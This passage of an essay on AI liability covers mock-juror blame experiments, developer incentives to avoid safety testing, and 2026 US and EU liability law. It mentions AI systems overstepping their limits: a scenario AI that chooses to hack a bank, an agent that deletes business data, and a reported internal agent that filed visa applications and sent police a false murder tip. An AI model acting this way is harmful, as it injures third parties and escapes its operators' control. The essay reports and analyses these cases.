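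The fourth study, with 159 participants, added a developer. In one version, Henry tells the AI to hack the bank, and the developer's tests had already shown that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them. The developer released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the other version, the AI chooses to hack the bank, and the developer had failed to test it enough to anticipate this. Henry had also gone grocery shopping while the AI worked, although the developer expected users to supervise it.

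| Average rating | Henry ordered the hack, and the developer ignored its test results | The AI chose to hack, and the developer tested too little |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for Henry | 88 | 36 |
| Blame for the AI | 49 | 68 |
| Blame for the developer | 78 | 82 |
| How far the developer could foresee the harm | 81 | 62 |

Participants rated the developer as highly causal in both versions (78 and 82), even though the developer's decision came long before the theft. When the AI chose the crime, participants blamed Henry the least, even though he had left it unsupervised. The crumple zone hypothesis predicts that he would take most of the blame, as the human closest to the machine.

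Carro and Lagnado conclude that the developer's presence reduced the blame on the user but not on the AI. In the version where the AI chose to hack, Henry's blame fell from 50 points without a developer to 36 with one. The evidence is rather weak. The two figures come from separate groups of participants in different studies, and the drop in Henry's blame is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). The AI's blame also fell, from 74 to 68, though this could easily be chance, and there was no significant difference between the two changes. When Henry ordered the hack himself, adding a developer made almost no difference to his blame.

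In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado left out the developer and instead described the AI as two components, a language model that plans and a tool that acts. Henry's blame fell to 28, a larger drop than when they added the developer. So people may have blamed him less simply because there was another party to consider, whether or not it was a company.

A developer that reads alarming test results and releases its product anyway seems to consciously disregard the risk, whereas one that tests too little seems negligent. Participants thought the developer with the test results was much better able to foresee the harm, but they did not blame it more. Its average blame rating was 4 points lower than the other developer's, and given the margin of error, its true average is unlikely to be more than about 4 points higher.

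This resembles earlier findings that people can distinguish mental states but ignore the distinction when they assign liability. It also counts against the view that people punish developers for having known and decided. However, the developer that ignored its tests shared the blame with a criminal who had ordered the theft, while the other developer shared it with a man who had made an innocent request. People might well have blamed the first developer more if the AI had chosen the crime in both versions.

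*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Lima and colleagues in which people held developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. That need not mean they thought developers were more at fault.

### Removing the machine

A jury can't order a chatbot to pay damages, because an AI system is not a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues therefore wanted to know what happens to the blame that people place on a machine when they have to divide it among people and companies. They recruited 199 American adults as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four stories about accidental harm:

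- A scammer's fake kidnapping call uses a voice that an AI system cloned from the victims' own videos.
- A man with kidney problems follows a weight-loss plan that a friend got from a chatbot.
- An editor gives an author's confidential manuscript to an AI system, and its contents leak.
- An AI agent deletes business data from a server whose manager had ignored advice to make backups.

The jurors first divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. The researchers then told them the AI could not bear legal fault and had them divide the fault again among the other three. Among the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks on both stories, 36 percent had given the AI some fault in at least one story. Jurors faulted the AI much more often for the leaked manuscript and the deleted data, where the deployer had helped cause the harm, than for the kidnapping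 and the diet.

Three jurors happened to divide the fault for the leaked manuscript in the same way at first, giving the victim 10 percent, the deployer 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. They disagreed about what to do when the AI was no longer an option:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | What the victim recovers on a $100,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror who moved the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
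| Juror who kept the other shares in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| Juror who moved fault to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

The last column assumes the common rule that a victim's own share of the fault reduces the compensation. The third juror's division of fault gives the victim $15,000 less than the first juror's, and it lowers the deployer's share below the original 40 percent.

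Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage", and how common it is depends on the benchmark. If the deployer should take over all of the AI's fault, some of it leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 cases (73 percent). If everyone's share should grow in proportion, as for the second juror, leakage occurred in only 26 of 95 cases (27 percent), excluding two in which the AI had received all of the fault. A juror had blamed the AI in only these 97 cases, about a quarter of all verdicts, so a disproportionate shift toward the victim or the user occurred in roughly 7 percent of verdicts overall.

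The 73 percent figure depends on a contestable view about who should answer for the machine. There are good arguments for that view, since employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence at work. One juror agreed, writing that if a machine can't be accountable, "its creator should bear the burden". But a juror who rejects that view and divides the AI's share in proportion isn't making a factual mistake. The 27 percent is better evidence that people shift blame toward individuals, though the machine may not account for all of it. Every juror had to reconsider the verdict after losing the AI as an option, and without a group that simply repeated the task, it is hard to know how many would have changed their minds anyway.

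The study also provides some support for the path model. Jurors answered yes or no to whether each party had caused the harm, was obliged to prevent it and was able to prevent it. The model ranks a party higher if the juror answered yes to more of these questions. When two parties had both caused the harm unintentionally, the higher-ranked one received at least as much fault in 84 percent of comparisons, compared with 58 percent if the shares had been assigned at random. Jurors who attributed more planning ability or feeling to the AI systems they used every day were hardly any more likely to blame the AI in the stories.

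In the last part of the experiment, jurors could see what their percentages would mean in dollars. Some learned about rules with sharp cutoffs, such as one that gives the victim nothing if the victim is at least half at fault. Few adjusted their findings to get around such a rule. A juror's verdict moved across a cutoff in about 4 percent of these cases, compared with 2 percent among jurors who did not know about the cutoff.

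Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, so that a victim could collect the whole award from either. This would help the victim if a jury shifted blame from a company to a user who couldn't pay, but not if the jury shifted the blame to the victim.

Jurors in the study could not choose the developer as a separate target. Nguyen and colleagues reason that a deployer and a developer can settle their shares by contract. Some jurors seem to have merged the two anyway, since they wrote about what "the developer" should have programmed. Because all four stories concern unintentional harm, the results provide little evidence of how jurors would treat a company that knowingly accepted a danger.

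### Why the results conflict

The researchers behind these experiments often asked different questions, which may be why their results seem to disagree about whether people blame machines, their makers or the nearest human. Awad and colleagues asked people to judge a human and a machine that had both made mistakes in the same crash, while Franklin and colleagues compared separate crashes, each with one driver. Someone could reasonably blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for hitting a cyclist, and also blame a human who was supposed to be supervising the car more than the car itself. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham point out that earlier work had mostly studied either a single agent or a machine under human supervision, and rarely a human and a machine that each acted independently.

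The machine's autonomy also greatly affects blame. Henry received most of the blame when he specified the crime and much less when the AI chose it. A driver who shares control of a car still has a duty to watch the road, which may be why people blame human drivers in Awad's stories. On this view, a moral crumple zone is most likely to form around someone whose recognized job is to supervise the machine, such as a safety driver. Henry was an ordinary customer, and probably few people expect a customer to supervise a chatbot.

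The choice of targets can also affect the results mechanically. Nguyen's jurors had to make their shares add up to 100 percent, so removing the AI had to increase somebody else's share. Carro and Lagnado let people rate each party independently, and the ratings in the version where the AI chose the crime add up to 187. Participants didn't have to lower Henry's blame when the developer appeared, so the decline is more interesting, if it is real. A study that never mentions the developer can't show how much people would have blamed the developer.

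The biggest difference between the two studies is probably what the characters did. Carro and Lagnado's participants knew that the developer had either ignored its tests or run too few. In two of Nguyen's four stories, the fake kidnapping and the weight-loss plan, the researchers deliberately gave the deployer no part in causing the harm. The kidnapping scam succeeded partly because one of the victims failed to check that the call was real. It isn't surprising that participants judged developers harshly in one study and victims harshly in the other. Different stories could have reversed these results, so neither establishes a general tendency to blame people in a particular role.

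The chatbot lawsuits combine these features in a way that no experiment has tested. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT. Adam Raine was both the user and the victim, so any blame that jurors moved away from the machine and the company would fall on a 16-year-old who died. Jurors might well be reluctant to blame him, but OpenAI invites them to by arguing that he broke its rules. Unlike Nguyen's jurors, they would also hear evidence about what the company knew when it relaxed its instructions on suicide.

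## How developers respond when deliberation is held against them

Evidence of what a company knew can greatly increase what it has to pay, as Ford and Tesla found. A company that expects this may study its products more carefully and fix the problems it finds, or it may study them less. Which response is cheaper depends mainly on how much the repairs would cost and how courts treat companies that never looked for problems.

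### When ignorance is cheaper

Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot and could first pay $1 million for a safety study. There is a 30 percent chance that the chatbot has a serious fault, which the study would reveal. If the fault isn't fixed, the developer will have to pay $50 million in compensation, whether or not it knew about the fault. Skipping the study therefore has an expected cost of $15 million (30 percent of $50 million).

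If the fault would cost $20 million to fix, the study is a good investment. The company pays $1 million for it and has a 30 percent chance of paying another $20 million, so its expected cost is $7 million.

Now suppose the fix costs $80 million, perhaps because the company would have to retrain the model and delay the launch. If it had to pay only compensation, the company would leave the fault alone, since $50 million is less than $80 million. But a jury may punish a company that knew about a fault and did nothing. If that adds $80 million in expected punitive damages, leaving the fault in place would cost $130 million, so the company would fix it. Doing the study then has an expected cost of $25 million, which is $1 million plus 30 percent of $80 million, while skipping the study still has an expected cost of only $15 million.

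The threat of punishment makes the company fix any fault it finds, but also gives it a reason not to look. Not looking is bad for the public if compensation understates the harm, as it often does when people die. Suppose the fault would kill ten people and courts would award each family $5 million. At the federal value of $13 million per death, the harm is $130 million. Skipping the study then costs society $39 million on average, compared with $25 million for studying and fixing, but the company saves $10 million by skipping it.

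In this example, skipping the study saves the company money only if the fix costs more than about $47 million. The law can also remove that advantage by penalizing companies for faults they failed to detect. If the fix costs $80 million, the study would be the cheaper choice when the expected penalty for an undetected fault is above about $33 million.

Real companies have other reasons to study their products. They may lose customers after a scandal, and a fault usually costs more to fix after launch. They also rarely know beforehand whether a fix will be cheap. The model shows only that punishing knowledge can discourage a company from acquiring it, and that this is most likely when the company suspects the answer would be very expensive.

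People sometimes avoid information for this kind of reason. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, participants could take $6 for themselves instead of $5. When they knew that taking the extra dollar would leave another person with $1 instead of $5, 74 percent turned it down. In another version, participants had to click a button, for free, to find out whether the extra dollar would hurt anyone, and 44 percent didn't click. The groups were small and participants faced no legal risk, but something similar has happened in patent law. American courts can triple the damages when a company infringes a patent willfully. In 2003, the lawyers Mark Lemley and Ragesh Tangri described how companies responded by telling engineers not to read patents.

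### The General Motors ignition switch

Viscusi thinks General Motors learned from verdicts like the one in the Anderson case to avoid safety analysis. His main example is a faulty ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars. The switch could slip from "run" to "off" while the car was moving, which cut the power and could prevent the airbags from inflating in a crash.

In 2005 a GM engineering manager estimated that changing the ignition switch would cost 90 cents per car plus $400,000 for machinery, and in 2007 GM estimated that a recall would cost $100 million. GM did not report the defect to federal regulators until February 2014, although companies must report a safety defect within five days of identifying it. GM attributed 13 deaths to the switch, but the administrator of its compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims by January 2015.

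The regulators' settlement with GM included a confidential memo that listed "judgment words" for staff to avoid, including "safety", "defect", "dangerous" and "problem", as well as "deathtrap", "Titanic" and "you're toast". Another memo gave "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen" as an example of an unhelpful comment. Officials classified the switch as a matter of customer convenience. Staff had names for two habits at meetings. The "GM nod" meant agreeing to a plan that nobody intended to carry out, and the "GM salute" meant crossing their arms and pointing at other people.

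Even GM's own figures supported a recall. At the $9.1 million per death that federal transport officials then used, 13 deaths amount to $118 million, more than the $100 million estimate, and 50 deaths amount to $455 million. Yet the 315-page investigation GM commissioned mentioned no safety study of the switch, and Viscusi could not find any recent analysis of the kind carmakers had produced in the 1970s.

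This is good evidence that fear of lawsuits affected how GM's employees wrote about safety, but weaker evidence that it stopped GM from analyzing risks. Viscusi accepts that nobody has established that causal link. The older analyses became public through lawsuits, so GM may have done newer ones that he never saw. Whatever analysis GM did, its engineers, investigators and lawyers had all known about the defect, according to the acting head of the regulator.

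The early part of the story also doesn't fit the model. At the 2005 estimate, a better switch for a million new cars would have cost only $1.3 million, so a company that avoided only expensive discoveries would have made the change. But a general habit of not writing "defect" applies to cheap faults as well as expensive ones, so it probably costs a company much more than the model implies. In 2015 GM paid $900 million to resolve a federal criminal case about its concealment of the switch defect.

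### Signs of avoidance at technology companies

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had interfered with research on the dangers of virtual reality for children. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality business since 2022. School districts suing Meta have separately alleged that it abandoned a 2020 study after finding that people felt less depressed and anxious when they stopped using Facebook for a week. Meta says the study's method was flawed. The alleged conduct closely resembles the behavior in the model, but no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

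Companies can also avoid keeping records of what they know. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats during an antitrust case. Many of the messages had disappeared automatically after 24 hours. A company with this habit would presumably leave fewer records of safety discussions too, though that case wasn't about safety.

The evidence about AI models is less direct. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports that one of Anthropic's internal agents tried to fill out US visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic told the governments involved only months later, apparently because it hadn't discovered the incidents until it went back through its logs, which a company trying to remain ignorant would not have done.

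However, the government's response could discourage such searches. The White House ordered AI companies to disclose any known incidents of this kind immediately. Its AI task force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). That duty doesn't cover incidents nobody has noticed, so if officials punish late discovery as severely as late reporting, a company's safest policy may be never to reread its old logs. Officials could avoid this by treating companies more leniently when they find old incidents themselves and report them at once.

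### Leaving the choice to training, chance or users

A developer may also try to avoid appearing to have made the harmful choice, for example by leaving it to training. An engineer who writes a rule for unavoidable collisions creates a document that a lawyer can read to a jury, but a team that trains a car by rewarding safe trips may never write down what the car should do in such a collision. If courts judged developers more harshly for writing the rule, developers would have an incentive to build systems whose behavior is harder to predict and correct.

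There is some evidence that developers have not taken this route. OpenAI publishes many of its guidelines for how its models should behave, which helped the Raines' lawyers compare successive versions of its instructions on suicide. Publishing the guidelines made the company easier to sue, but also let outsiders criticize them before anyone sued.

Some legislators and campaigners would bar developers from blaming a model's autonomy. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model bill from a group that campaigns against extreme risks, states that a developer could never defend itself by arguing that its model "acted on its own". Systems that continue to learn after release are a harder case. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that they complicate the idea of a fixed design, since a chatbot that was safe at launch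 may become harmful later. But developers also decide at design time whether to let a released chatbot keep learning and how closely to monitor it.

Randomizing is a weaker way to avoid blame. A developer that programs a lottery knows the odds of each outcome more exactly than if it had left the decision to training, and the injured person's family would still ask why it used a lottery.

Developers can instead pass the choice to users. In 2017 Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that would let passengers decide how far their car should favor their lives over other people's. This would move part of the responsibility to the passenger. The manufacturer would still choose the range of settings and the default, which many owners would probably never change. If a pedestrian dies because of a selfish setting, the family can fairly complain that the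 manufacturer offered it.

Making users responsible for supervision raises the same problem, as the Uber and Tesla crashes showed. A company can fairly rely on users who have the time, information and ability to intervene, but a warning that it expects most people to ignore does little to reduce its blame.

Developers can also use contracts to pass on the cost. The Future of Life Institute says they do this to shift liability onto smaller companies that can't test or repair the underlying model. Its bill would void agreements that force others to cover the liability of a frontier developer, roughly one that builds the most powerful general-purpose models. This seems sensible for faults that only the developer could have found, but it is less clearly right when a hospital ignores the developer's advice and removes a model's safeguards.

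### Negligence and willful blindness

A developer that fails to run a reasonable test can be negligent. In the example, the study costs $1 million and has a 30 percent chance of revealing a $130 million harm. Even if the fix costs $80 million, studying and fixing saves $14 million on average, so skipping the study looks careless.

But a finding of negligence may not change the company's calculation, because it normally requires the company to pay compensation, and the model already includes that payment. Negligence law increases the cost of ignorance only where the company would otherwise have escaped payment. To make ignorance unprofitable in the expensive case, courts would have to impose an additional penalty for not looking.

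The US Supreme Court applied the doctrine of willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A company in Hong Kong had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents but didn't tell him that it was a copy. The Court held that a person is willfully blind, and so counts as knowing a fact, if they believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and deliberately avoid learning of it. The company met both conditions.

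The developer in the model might not meet the first requirement, because a 30 percent chance of a fault is probably not a "high probability", but its conduct could still be reckless. A 30 percent chance of killing ten people is a very serious risk, and a developer that cancels the study because of what it might reveal is aware of that risk and disregards it. Conscious disregard, the usual test for punitive damages in California, doesn't always require certainty that the fault exists.

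Deliberate ignorance is hard to achieve because somebody has to guess what a study would find before deciding it isn't worth doing, and that guess is itself knowledge of a risk. If juries punished deliberate avoidance with the same $80 million, avoidance would no longer save the company money once plaintiffs could expect to prove it in more than about 42 percent of cases. The company's best protection would be a vague culture in which nobody asks about the risk, as at GM, rather than an explicit decision to cancel a test.

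In his 1999 article *Contrived Ignorance*, the philosopher David Luban distinguishes a fox, who plans to do wrong and arranges to be ignorant so that he will have a defense, from an ostrich, who prefers not to know. Some ostriches would have stopped if they had learned the truth. Likewise, a developer that avoided learning about a fault in its chatbot is less culpable if it would have fixed the fault than if it would have released the chatbot anyway. In either case, it is more culpable than a company that ran a sensible test and missed the fault, because it put people at risk to protect itself.

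### Laws that require records

Legislators can make avoidance harder by requiring companies to assess and document certain risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of those risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows only 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

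These laws make it harder for companies to claim ignorance of the dangers they cover. If a company's framework describes how a model might help someone build a biological weapon, the company cannot easily argue that it never foresaw this. If it promised to delay any model that crossed a certain threshold and then released one, a plaintiff could use the promise as evidence that the company knew what a reasonable precaution was. But a plaintiff would need the test results to prove that the company knew a particular model was dangerous, because the framework alone doesn't show that.

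Employees' doubts can provide more specific evidence. "I'm not comfortable with this release" proves little, since in a large company somebody is uncomfortable with almost every release. A message reporting that the model gave usable instructions for an attack in 40 of 200 tests is much stronger evidence, especially if it reached the person who approved the launch. A lawyer seeking punitive damages against a company in California would want to show how far up the warning went, because the law there requires that someone senior was at fault.

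SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous channel for employees working on critical safety risks to report concerns, and normally to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A senior executive who received such a report would have difficulty claiming that only the engineers knew about the problem. But the company's written response could also be its best defense if it shows that someone investigated the concern properly.

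Vague public statements are less useful to plaintiffs. According to Kahn, Axios reported in October 2026 that top AI executives and researchers "believe a major incident is inevitable". That belief is at most statistical knowledge about the industry, and it doesn't establish that any of them knew of an unjustifiable danger in their own product.

These laws have two gaps. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so a company could comply fully without studying how its chatbot affects a suicidal teenager. The fines are also small compared with what a company could save by not studying a risk. In the earlier example, it would take a $33 million fine for skipping the study to change the company's choice, so a $1 million fine would not be enough unless breaking the law also made a large jury award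 more likely.

Companies can also comply while revealing very little, for example by writing vague frameworks or by having lawyers direct sensitive studies and then claiming the results are confidential legal advice. Under American law, attorney-client privilege protects communications with lawyers but doesn't normally protect the underlying facts. At the Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Roll Call reports, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing group Apollo Research recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use. He also wanted companies to preserve agents' "chain of thought", the written reasoning that some models produce before acting. An automatic record like this is harder to soften than a memo, though it may not reveal everything that influenced the model.

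### Protecting good-faith analysis

The opposite approach is to promise companies that an honest analysis won't be used to punish them. Viscusi proposes doing this by stopping plaintiffs from introducing sound cost-benefit analyses as evidence. Companies that found a safety feature worthwhile and left it out would get no protection. Viscusi also suggests that companies could eventually submit their analyses to the Department of Transportation for approval, and that approved choices could be a defense against negligence claims.

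The model gives some support to this idea. Suppose the developer thinks a fix is equally likely to cost $20 million or $200 million. Without protection, it would leave an expensive fault unfixed and pay $130 million, so its expected cost is $23.5 million if it does the study and $15 million if it doesn't. With protection, it would pay only $50 million for leaving that fault, because a $200 million fix is not worth it to prevent $130 million of harm. The expected cost of doing the study falls to $11.5 million, so the developer does the study and fixes the fault if the fix costs $20 million.

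But Viscusi's safe harbor would not protect a company that skipped the $80 million fix, because that fix passes the cost-benefit test. The company would still save money by not looking for the fault. The proposal removes a reason to avoid studies without making companies pay for the harm they fail to discover. It would also be difficult to apply to chatbots, since officials have a standard value for a prevented road death but no comparable figure for a month of delusion or dependence.

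A broader kind of safe harbor rewards companies for following a recognized process. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some state proposals would protect companies that follow practices such as the AI risk management framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. Texas already gives companies a defense against some state penalties if they discover a violation through their own testing, including attempts to provoke bad behavior from a system. This rule directly addresses the problem in the model, because it makes discovering the fault an advantage. However, the defense applies only when the state's attorney general enforces the law that created it, so it doesn't stop an injured person from suing under other laws.

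Companies could document a careful process without making the product safer. A company can follow a framework for identifying and managing its risks and still not know whether a particular chatbot should stay in a conversation about suicide. It would be better if legal protection depended on acting reasonably on test results as well as on running the tests. That would bring back some of the uncertainty that companies want to escape, but without this condition the law would protect a company that found a lethal fault and did nothing about it.

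### Strict liability

Strict liability makes the developer's state of mind irrelevant to compensation, so a company can no longer avoid paying by being ignorant. It also fits the argument in *Greenman* that manufacturers are better placed than victims to bear the cost.

Liability regardless of fault doesn't remove every reason to avoid studying a risk. The company in the example already has to pay $50 million either way, but ignorance is still cheaper because that compensation covers less than half of the harm and only a company that knew faces additional punishment. If the company had to pay the full $130 million in every case, ignorance would cost $39 million on average and studying would cost $25 million. The size of the award therefore matters as much as the rule about fault.

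The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed awarding punitive damages without proof of malice when a smaller AI accident shows that a developer took an uninsurable risk of catastrophe. A developer who didn't know about the risk could then owe more in damages without being treated as a deliberate wrongdoer. However, courts would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, and competent experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100.

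The European Union has adopted a more conventional form of strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it explicitly covers software, including AI systems. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not fault. Damage includes medically recognized psychological harm and the loss of personal data.

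The directive also makes withholding evidence risky. If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can rebut that presumption. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

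A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, although member states may restrict this defense. The defense depends on what science could have revealed rather than what the company knew, so a developer gains nothing by not running a test that others could have run. The company also remains responsible for defects that arise through updates or learning under its control.

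The directive doesn't cover every loss, and it excludes most non-commercial open-source software. Each country decides how much compensation its courts award. The directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, so European companies will usually risk less by writing a frank internal memo, but they may also pay less than the full social cost of a death.

### The American debate in autumn 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, thought existing liability laws would work better than new rules. But Eastland notes that few precedents exist on who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful companies must be. Weil warned that an agent could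 do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable".

This uncertainty weakens liability as an incentive to take care. A company that can't predict whether a court will hold it responsible can't tell how much testing is worthwhile, and a small chance of a very large damages award may encourage it to conceal risks as much as to reduce them.

Congress has several proposals for filling the gap. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Hawley and Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). People could sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings, and could bring strict liability claims. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) adds that a deployer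 could ask a court to dismiss it from a case if the developer was available and able to pay. An article on Bexis's blog (2025) objects that the bill's findings treat chatbot harms as established before any court had held a chatbot's maker liable.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released in October 2026, goes further. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc says the act would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute's model bill is narrower, applying strict liability only to catastrophic harm, such as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The bill counts harm from a single event or over any 12-month period, so separate deaths could together reach the threshold. Adding up deaths this way is a poor test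 of culpability, but a reasonable way to decide when a large company should pay.

Another group of senators was considering a duty of care instead. Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A developer that had run no tests would then have a problem before anyone was injured. But *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the draft could replace the state record-keeping laws with a weaker federal request for proof.

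The objections to strict liability are partly practical. Kahn warns that it might not work, could limit open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The concern about open source is serious. The Future of Life Institute would hold a developer that publishes a model's weights liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after release, which might persuade some companies not to publish their models. That could be good or bad, depending on how dangerous those models are.

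A company that can't pay has less reason to care about liability. Kahn mentioned in an October 2026 newsletter that Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy. Even a very rich company might be unable to compensate the victims of a large cyberattack or an artificial epidemic. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate harms, but insurers might refuse to cover the largest ones. A direct power to stop a release seems more useful in those cases than a promise of compensation.

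Strict liability could also make users less careful, so economists usually combine it with a rule that considers the victim's negligence, as Viscusi (2012) notes in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* He and Michael Moore found that low liability costs were associated with more spending on product research, and very high costs with less. He also cites a study linking limits on lawsuits to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths over two decades. These correlations come from older industries, and cause and effect are hard to separate, but they suggest that making developers pay more won't always produce safer products, especially if the awards are huge and hard to predict.
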